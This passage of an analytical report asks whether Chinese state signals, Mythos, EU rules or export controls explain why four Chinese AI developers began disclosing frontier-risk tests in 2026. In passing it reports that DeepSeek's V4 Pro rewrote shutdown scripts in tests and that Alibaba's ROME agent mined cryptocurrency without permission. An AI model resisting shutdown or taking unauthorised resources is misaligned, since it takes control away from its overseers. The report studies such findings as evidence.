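| No real change | 15 of 400 (3.8%) | 16 of 457 (3.5%) |
| Sharp rise | 1 of 400 (0.3%) | 30 of 457 (6.6%) |
| Sharp fall | 30 of 400 (7.5%) | 1 of 457 (0.2%) |

All three cases give the same total. A split by year would distinguish them, but press accounts of the count give only pooled figures, so the share before and after each framework can't be calculated from them. SecurityLab writes that the pace of releases is growing noticeably faster than public testing, which would imply a falling share, but the article contains no yearly numbers.

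SemiAnalysis found no published safety results for 93% of reasoning models. SecurityLab presents this as the most conspicuous gap, but the figure for all releases is slightly worse, at 94.9%. Chinese developers released nearly all their reasoning models after the first framework, so the lower figure suggests that disclosure may have risen a little since then. However, reasoning models also include many flagships, for which developers publish longer reports anyway, and a difference of two percentage points is too small to be strong evidence.

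The count also doesn't reflect what developers tested, so a company could respond fully to official concern about frontier risk without changing the total. If Z.ai replaced a multiple-choice quiz about safe behaviour with a month of hacking tests, for example, its contribution to the 31 would stay the same.

Some safety results are published well after a model's release, so the newest models may look worse now than they will later. A model released in January 2025 had 20 months to get a safety result before SemiAnalysis closed its sample, while one released in August 2026 had a few weeks. Half the late results took longer than 42 days, so some of the summer's releases may have safety results by now. A comparison between years would need to allow each model the same amount of time, for example by counting only results published within 90 days of release.

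### What counts as a release

SemiAnalysis gave every release the same weight, so a flagship with more than a trillion parameters counts as much as a version small enough to run on a phone. The nine developers averaged about 95 releases each, far more than the number of flagships any of them has made.

The number of variants a company releases can change the percentage even if its safety work stays the same. Suppose Lotus, an invented developer, publishes safety tests of one flagship model every year. In the first year it also releases nine small variants without separate tests, so it has results for 10% of its models. The next year it does the same amount of testing but releases 19 variants, and the share falls to 5%.

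Leaving out the variants would create a different problem. If the developer has trained a variant further, it may have lost some of the original's refusals, and the original's results may no longer apply. Users had good reason to want a hacking score for GLM-5.3 Flash, for instance, because Z.ai released it while the full model was delayed. A compressed copy usually behaves much like the original, so a second set of tests would add little.

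The share of all releases that come with safety results measures how likely a randomly chosen Chinese model is to have them. The share of flagships that do is better evidence about whether developers responded to frontier risk, because the most capable models are the most likely to pose it.

The table roughly groups the four developers' main documents by date and shows their strict ratings on the disclosure scale. It excludes unrated documents and the report DeepSeek commissioned.

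| Date of document | Documents rated | With any safety result | With a frontier-risk result (step 3 or 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Framework 1.0 | 3 | 2 (67%) | 0 |
| Between Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0 | 7 | 2 (29%) | 0 |
| Between Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | 11 | 2 (18%) | 1 |
| After Framework 3.0, to 6 December 2026 | 2 | 1 (50%) | 1 |

The numbers are so small that a single document moves the last row by 50 percentage points, but they rule out a general improvement after the first framework. Developers published results of some kind less often in the two years after it than before, and the two frontier-risk results, for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, did not appear until August 2026 or later. Allowing three months for each framework to take effect moves several documents into earlier rows, but the period before the first framework still has the highest share.

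### Grades from two editions of the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index avoids the problem of small variants because its reviewers grade whole companies and, for risk assessment, look at current flagship models. It also has more than one edition. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for the winter 2025 edition until 8 November 2025, almost two months after Framework 2.0, and for the next until 3 June 2026.

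| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, winter 2025 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | D | D- | D+ | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D | F |

Risk assessment is the most relevant grade here because it is based on tests that companies have carried out, not on promises. Reviewers consider six things: dangerous-capability tests, how hard testers tried to draw out a model's full abilities, experiments on how much a model helps people cause harm, independent review of the company's tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. The Future of Life Institute publishes one grade for all six, so the F grades don't show exactly how each company did on dangerous-capability tests. The institute says the companies below Meta in this category offered "little to no substance to assess".

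The fall from D to F fits the companies' documents. The winter evidence could include the safety report for DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature* and the safety benchmark for GLM-4.5. By the following June, DeepSeek had released V3.2 and Z.ai GLM-5, both without safety results. A company that publishes safety results for one flagship model but not the next can lose marks even though the old results remain online.

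Stricter marking could also explain part of the fall. Seven experts grade the companies, each covering only some of the categories and choosing how much weight to give each item, and the Institute averages their grades. One panel member was new in 2026. Changes to the list of items are a less likely cause, because both items added that year were in a different category. Reviewers also mark against fixed standards rather than ranking the companies, so better tests by American companies should not have directly lowered the Chinese grades.

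The Institute gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by the American and European custom of publishing voluntary policies. Outside China, the French developer Mistral also received an F for risk assessment, and the American developer xAI received a D-. None of the nine companies graded had run an experiment on how much its flagship model helped people to cause harm.

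Reviewers found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and praised Alibaba for disclosing its models' tendencies to misbehave. Alibaba's grade for safety frameworks rose from F to D-, partly because it had a dedicated safety team, while Z.ai stayed at D- and DeepSeek at F. But none of the three had published a full framework by June, and signing a general pledge improved a company's grade only slightly.

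The summer edition came too early to cover the GLM-5.3 delay or DeepSeek's policy, so a later edition could give both companies higher grades. But the two existing editions give no sign that developers had responded to Framework 2.0 by publishing more about risk assessment.

### Tests that companies keep private

Companies may test models without publishing the results, which limits what all these figures can show. China Economic Review notes this possibility for the 813 releases, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that public evidence makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. Official signals could therefore have changed testing without changing public documents. For example, developers might have begun testing for weapons and hacking risks soon after September 2024 and shown the results only to their managers or to officials.

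The objection is certainly right about content security, because companies need not publish the results of their mandatory assessments. The share of Chinese models that somebody has tested for political or otherwise illegal content must be far higher than 3.6%.

There is much less evidence of private frontier-risk tests. DeepSeek reportedly left some of these tests out of its *Nature* paper, and Alibaba gave no scores from its tests of Qwen4-Max. These cases show that some companies keep such results private, but not when the testing began. A company that was already running the same tests in early 2024 would not have been responding to the first framework.

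Tests by the government think tank CAICT show how much can go undisclosed even when an official body does the testing. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reports that CAICT released its first AI safety evaluations in April 2024, five months before the first framework, so government-backed safety testing did not originate with that framework.

In July 2025 CAICT released evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from GLM and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated risk as controllable for one model, low for three and medium for nine. The other two were presumably rated high-risk, since ChinAI also reports that the tests identified high risks.

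CAICT anonymised most of its results. Only six of the 15 models came from DeepSeek and Z.ai, so at least three of the nine medium-risk models must have been Qwen models. Readers can't tell which Qwen models were medium-risk, or whether DeepSeek's two models were among the safest or the most dangerous, so the results are almost no help in choosing between Qwen and GLM. Anonymous results would also fail SemiAnalysis's rule, because nobody could match them to a particular model.

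The ratings are also weak evidence about frontier risk. CAICT's evaluations have covered many kinds of risk, and a medium rating could reflect a model's willingness to insult people as much as its knowledge of explosives. In 2026, CAICT launched another round of evaluations that includes a part on frontier safety, and it sought participants through the AI Industry Alliance. If companies join and CAICT again withholds their names, testing for frontier risk could increase considerably without any more results appearing in model cards.

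Other official testing may focus on more ordinary faults. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that Chinese authorities had started to build a safety benchmark for AI models. Chen mentions two concerns, data leaks and hallucinations (false information that a model presents as fact), and neither is a frontier risk.

Concordia AI runs its own tests on Chinese and foreign models for its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, covering cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Because it applies the same tests to models from many companies, readers can compare them without relying on each developer's choice of benchmark. But the results don't show what a developer already knew. If a model scores poorly on biological risk, its developer may never have tested for it, or may have seen the same score a month before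 launch and released the model anyway.

There is some reason to doubt that private frontier-risk testing was extensive. In 2026, Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, which included questions about outside testing before release. It could have described work missing from its public documents, but it still received an F for risk assessment. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply, which is harder to interpret. Matt Sheehan's low opinion of Chinese frontier-risk testing is another reason for doubt, though he was comparing China with the United States, not measuring change over time.

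Extensive private testing should also leave some traces, because a company that found a serious problem might delay a release, remove dangerous training data or strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba all described such steps between August and November 2026, but there are few signs of them in the previous two years. Any hidden increase in testing before that summer therefore had little visible effect on what the companies released. Testing could still have increased, because a team that tested a weaker model, found nothing alarming and released it on schedule would have left no trace.

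## Whether the state's signals or something else explain the timing

On a generous count, all four developers disclosed something about frontier risk between August and November 2026. The table compares those dates with those of the state's main signals and other events that might explain the timing.

Each lag is the time, in rounded months, to a developer's first disclosure at step 3 or above. For Alibaba, the lag ends with the launch of Qwen4-Max, which came without figures. For DeepSeek, it ends with the assessment the company commissioned from Concordia AI. The lags exclude DeepSeek's unrated safety tests of January 2024. Lags that start with the agent guidelines or Anthropic's Mythos are counted from the middle of the month.

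| | Z.ai | Moonshot | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 or higher | June 2024 | July 2025 | July 2024 | September 2025 |
| Step 2 or higher | August 2026 | July 2025 | July 2024 | September 2025 |
| Step 3 or higher | 14 August 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 16 November 2026, without figures | 26 November 2026, commissioned |
| Step 4 | 14 August 2026 | 23 October 2026 | Not reached | Not reached |
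| Lag from Framework 1.0, 9 September 2024 | 23 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
| Lag from the AI Safety Commitments, 24 December 2024 | 20 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| Lag from the Politburo session, 25 April 2025 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| Lag from Framework 2.0, 15 September 2025 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Lag from the agent guidelines, May 2026 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Lag from Xi's speech, 17 July 2026 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Lag from Framework 3.0, 14 September 2026 | Came first | 1 | 2 | 2 |
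| Lag from Mythos, April 2026 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Lag from reports of export talks, 8 July 2026 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Lag from EU enforcement, 2 August 2026 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Lag from the draft export controls, 16 October 2026 | Came first | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Alibaba and Z.ai published their first safety results before Beijing's first signal. Moonshot's misuse tests of K2 came ten months after that signal and are the most plausible example of an early effect, but Moonshot left such tests out of its next report.

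Frontier-risk disclosure changed much more abruptly. None of the four developers made any in the 23 months after the first framework, and then all four did within 104 days. If the four dates had fallen independently and at random over the 818 days from the first framework to 6 December 2026, the chance of all four falling within 104 days of each other would be 4r³ − 3r⁴, where r is 104/818, or about 0.7%. The developers therefore probably responded to a common cause or copied one another, though the calculation can't show which.

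### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | When disclosure should change | Which risks it should cover | Who should move first |
|---|---|---|---|
| State signals | Within months of the 2024 and 2025 signals | Cyberattack, weapons and loss of control | Companies that signed pledges or helped draft guidance |
| Hacking skill, made vivid by Mythos | After April 2026, or with a developer's first strong hacking model | Cyberattack | The developer with the best hacking model |
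| Peer review | When a journal publishes a paper | Whatever the referees ask about | Developers that submit papers |
| Outside tests and criticism | A few months after a critical report | The risks in that report | The developer it criticised |
| EU rules | Around August 2025, when duties began, or August 2026, when enforcement did | All the EU's categories of systemic risk | Developers of the largest models offered in Europe |
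| Chinese export controls | After the talks of summer 2026 or the October draft | Cyberattack | The companies in the talks |

### State signals

The 2024 and 2025 signals do not explain the timing. The AI Safety Commitments were the most direct of these signals and the most likely to have an effect, but Z.ai, the quickest of the known signatories, still took 20 months to publish a frontier-risk result.

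The order in which the companies acted also counts against the state's signals as the explanation. Alibaba has been closely involved in official guidance, but it is the only one of the four with no frontier-risk figures. Moonshot is not known to have signed the commitments and appears on neither list of drafters, yet it acted before Alibaba and DeepSeek.

There is some direct evidence that the early frameworks had not changed the industry's priorities. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* was written by a participant in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts. It reported in May 2026, eight months after Framework 2.0, that Chinese policymakers and companies were still mainly concerned with matters such as American chip restrictions, model filing, content compliance and copyright. This is one person's impression, but it fits the documents.

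Chinese researchers outside the companies were already testing for frontier risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the Shanghai AI Laboratory's assessment of such risks in February, two months before Mythos. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's head, co-wrote it. Official concern may have influenced state-backed laboratories well before it influenced companies. The work also shows that a developer wanting to run such tests in 2025 could have found the methods in China.

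Xi's speech fits better because it came at least three months before the disclosures by Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The speech still can't explain Z.ai's delay under the three-month rule. Its subject is also a poor match, because Xi stressed human control, while Z.ai and Moonshot published results only on hacking.

### Hacking skill and Mythos

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and restricted it to selected American organisations. Shen (2026) reported that the model had alarmed industries around the world because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen that China might also come to see such models as too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

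This explanation fits both the timing and the subject. Z.ai acted four months after Mythos, Moonshot after six and Alibaba after seven, and all three concentrated on hacking. Z.ai also had the most capable open model for hacking at the time.

The companies seem to have reacted mainly to the growing skill of their own models rather than to news of Mythos. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 two months after Mythos without any hacking results, and Moonshot launched K3 three months after it without any safety results. Each company disclosed a hacking risk only with its next model, which scored more than twice as high as the earlier one on a test of building exploits. But GLM-5.2 and K3 launched so soon after Mythos that the companies may not have had time to respond to the news.

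GLM-5.3 had also come close to matching Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic was withholding, at completing exploits. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 completed a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Its developer could hardly present a model with that capability as just another programming assistant.

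Dangerous capability explains DeepSeek's testing less well. DeepSeek commissioned the broadest tests of any of the four developers for a model that was weaker than the best open model in every area. Hacking skill also can't explain why DeepSeek asked about manipulation and loss of control. And dangerous capability doesn't always lead to disclosure. Outside researchers found that Moonshot's K2.5 might help people make weapons, but Moonshot published no biological tests of the models that followed.

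### Referees and outside testers

Peer review is the best explanation for the safety report in DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, because the referees asked for it. It can't explain the disclosures of late 2026, because none of them appeared in a journal.

Criticism from outside testers is harder to assess as an explanation because there was so much of it. For DeepSeek, the sequence of events suggests that it may have contributed. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported on 11 May that V4 Pro's safeguards were brittle against requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Concordia AI, in an assessment that DeepSeek paid for, found the August version much safer. The assessment also covered the resistance to shutdown that AsiaOne had reported in October. It found that V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

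DeepSeek may have commissioned the assessment because of the earlier criticism, but it has not confirmed this. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company did not answer a request for comment on the assessment. It also reports that Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release that month. If outside testing was becoming normal for Chinese developers, DeepSeek may have been following its rivals as much as answering its critics.

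The other companies responded to criticism selectively or not at all. US government testers criticised GLM-5.2 in July for both its answers on biology and its hacking skill, but Z.ai published only hacking scores for its next model. Moonshot launched K3 without safety results, even after an unusually full independent evaluation of K2.5. Critics may have influenced how companies handled hacking, but the companies already had other reasons to act on it.

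### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

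The three-month rule is less useful for an enforcement date than for a speech, because companies knew the date well in advance and could have prepared for it. Even Z.ai's announcement, 12 days after enforcement began, is not too early to be a response. The test therefore has to be the content of what the companies published.

Z.ai and Moonshot reported on only one of the European Code's four categories of risk. Alibaba described precautions for two, cyberattacks and weapons. Only DeepSeek's documents resemble those written for the Code, so its policy is worth comparing closely with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet the Code and California law.

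| Feature | OpenAI's framework | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|
| General term | Systemic risk | Systemic risk, also called frontier risk |
| Hacking | Cyber offence | Cyberattack |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Influence on people | Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Loss of control | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Almost the same wording, in Chinese |
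| How tiers work | By what a model can do | By rank against other models |
| Form of the public document | Summary of an internal framework | Summary of an internal framework |
| Stated purpose | To meet legal requirements | To manage risk and keep the value of open source |

The similarities are too close to be a coincidence. OpenAI and DeepSeek also both refer to a safety margin between the remaining risk and the level they consider unacceptable.

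However, DeepSeek could have taken this language from sources other than the law. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers companies a template (2025) that also covers systemic risk, outside evaluators, model reports and responsibility for decisions. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has used the Code's categories in its work on safety benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared testing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba with the Code nine months before enforcement began.

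Concordia AI is the most likely route by which the EU's terms reached DeepSeek. It co-wrote the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines and called its November report a "systemic risk assessment". In 2026 the European AI Office also selected it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on outside evaluators. However, the first version of its framework treated systemic risks as separate from misuse and loss of control, whereas DeepSeek and the EU use the term for all three. DeepSeek may have taken its terms from a later version, from Concordia AI's staff or from the EU's Code itself.

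The policy omits nuclear and radiological weapons, the first of two features that count against compliance as its main purpose. OpenAI's framework includes both alongside biological and chemical weapons, even though OpenAI concentrates its safeguards on biology and chemistry and says outsiders can't fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. A company writing for European regulators would have had little reason to leave out nuclear and radiological weapons.

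The other piece of evidence is how DeepSeek describes responsibility. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must allocate the roles of oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. DeepSeek gives its ethics committee the job of supervising and carrying out the policy, but the accounts of the policy don't assign anyone to the four European roles. The full internal policy might do so, so this is weaker evidence than the omission of weapons.

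DeepSeek explained the policy by pointing to a leap in models' capabilities and growing research on their risks, as quoted in National Business Daily's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The company also wants to manage those risks without giving up the benefits of open source, according to 刘. The accounts of the policy mention neither a European legal motive nor a Chinese official signal. Either could still have been a cause, since a company might prefer not to admit that a regulator had forced it to act.

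The duties may not apply to DeepSeek. The EU exempts free, open-source models from the Code's documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The main threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ calculations during training, and Tech Jack Solutions noted that DeepSeek had not disclosed how many it used for V4.

The size of V4 doesn't settle the question. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters a model uses at a time and by the number of text fragments in its training. Suppose a model of V4's size, 1.6 trillion parameters, uses only 50 billion at a time and learns from 30 trillion fragments:

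6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴

That invented model would fall just below the threshold.

DeepSeek also released the official version of V4 Pro on 13 August, 11 days after enforcement began (Reuters, *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion*, 2026). Concordia AI's assessment followed more than three months later. A company worried about European fines would have wanted that assessment ready for the launch.

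### China's export controls

Beijing could influence open releases more directly than through speeches. On 8 July Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The most restrictive option was to bar public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), by the American security think tank CNAS.

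Later that month Kendra Schaefer suggested on a Trivium China podcast how the government might compromise. Users would get a new model online at once, but the developer would have to pass a strict security assessment or obtain approval before publishing the weights. Z.ai did something very similar weeks later, although it presented the assessment as its own decision.

The three-month rule may be too strict for this case, because a company that already has the scores can postpone a release in a day. Z.ai had also talked with the ministry directly, which gave it more information than a developer would get from a speech, so the talks could have influenced its delay. But a gap before the weights appear doesn't prove official pressure, since Moonshot had already planned an 11-day gap for K3 without citing safety.

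The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published their draft export controls, which included 23 entries on AI, on 16 October. According to EconoTimes, the ministries proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code and to restrict technology that helps find software flaws. Companies also had to register certain exports in advance until the final list took effect.

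The draft came too late to have caused Z.ai's delay or Moonshot's removal of hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max a month after the draft, so the draft could have affected the wording of the launch but not the model's training.

The exemptions make the draft's effect on disclosure harder to predict. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, as would access through a website or programming interface. A developer expecting tighter rules might therefore hurry to publish weights instead of pausing for tests. The reported controls also limit only what companies may export and don't require them to publish safety results.

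DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a social media account linked to state television, cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). DeepSeek published its risk policy six weeks later, so registration evidently did not require publication. DeepSeek could still have promised the policy to officials, or hoped that it would make later approvals easier.

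### Developers outside China

Open-weight developers outside China should have started to disclose more in the second half of 2026 if Mythos or rising hacking skill caused the change, but not if Chinese state signals did. No count like SemiAnalysis's covers those developers. The best available check is the AI Safety Index, but its latest edition stops at 3 June, before that period begins.

Up to that date the index shows no general improvement among them. The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last overall, while Meta, which released Llama 4 with open weights, rose from sixth place to fourth. Mistral is based in the EU and can't easily avoid its rules, so its ranking is also evidence that those rules weren't a strong influence before they were enforced. The index can't show whether Mistral or Meta became more open after August, the comparison that would matter most.

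### Causes that may have worked together

Mythos probably influenced the Chinese state as well as the companies. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the Chinese and American presidents met in mid-May and agreed to official talks on AI. The American side wanted to keep powerful models from reaching non-state actors, which bears directly on open weights. The same week, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign-policy think tank, cited Mythos in an essay on why the two countries needed to manage AI risks together. If Mythos prompted both the official warnings and the companies' tests, they would appear around the same time even if neither caused the other.

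Official signals may also have made it safe to publish the results of tests that companies already had reason to run. A developer that announced in 2025 that its model was good at breaking into computers might have feared scrutiny from regulators. After Xi spoke publicly about loss of control and endorsed open source in the same speech, the announcement would have looked responsible. Four weeks is too short for a new testing programme but long enough to approve the release of existing scores, so this could explain the timing for Z.ai as well as the later developers.

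The theory that developers were waiting for the state's permission to disclose risks has some support. DeepSeek had reportedly tested for frontier risks by September 2025 without publishing the results. But at the end of 2025, months before Xi's speech, Alibaba's team described how its ROME agent had mined cryptocurrency without permission, so at least one group of Chinese developers evidently already felt free to report alarming behaviour.

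A third explanation combines the state's signals with the companies' interest in open weights. Once the ministry had discussed barring public releases, a developer whose model was strong at hacking had a reason to show that it could manage the risk itself. Z.ai and Moonshot did so for models they were about to publish, and DeepSeek wrote rules for future releases. Alibaba, which kept Qwen4-Max's weights closed, had less reason to do so and published no figures on dangerous capabilities. This explanation fits all four developers, but the pattern would look the same if those releasing weights were more careful because they couldn't take them back.

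The developers could also have copied one another. In August, Z.ai delayed a model on safety grounds, attracted favourable comment and still published the weights two weeks later, which made a similar step less risky for Moonshot in October.

### What the dates can separate

The dates show that the 2024 and 2025 signals were not enough on their own to cause the frontier-risk disclosures, though they may have contributed. The dates also rule out peer review as an explanation for everything except the *Nature* paper, and they rule out Framework 3.0 and the draft export controls as explanations for Z.ai's disclosures. The EU rules remain a possible explanation for DeepSeek's, but the evidence is the language the rules and the disclosures share.

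Which of the remaining candidates could explain the timing depends on the assumed lead time. If it is three months, Xi's speech and the export talks could have influenced Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If it is two months, Framework 3.0 could also have influenced Alibaba and DeepSeek. If it is six months, the speech and the talks could not have influenced any of the developers, but Mythos could still have influenced all of them except Z.ai.

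Z.ai is the most informative case because it moved first and so can't have copied the others. Assuming a three-month lead time, only Mythos and the May guidelines on agents came early enough to have influenced its announcement, and the guidelines concern control of an agent's behaviour, not its hacking skill. Z.ai said it acted because GLM-5.3 had become better at hacking than the company expected. For the three developers that followed, the dates don't distinguish the effects of Mythos, stronger models, Xi's speech, the ministry's talks and Z.ai's example.
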